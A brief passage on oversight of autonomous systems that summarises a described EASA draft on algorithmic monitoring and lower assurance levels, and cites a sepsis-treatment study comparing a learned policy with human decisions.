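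For systems that act without a person present, oversight may become a technical component. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of EASA's June draft, describes an independent system that would do the monitoring otherwise done by a human. A run-time monitor combined with a shield could provide part of this oversight, but only for hazards that its designers had specified.

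The same summary describes a proposal that would let some systems qualify with a lower assurance level if they make operations safer overall, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. A developer would need evidence of how well people do the job without the system. Festor and colleagues compared a learned policy with human decisions in sepsis treatment, and their results for hazard A depend heavily on which human decisions count as errors.
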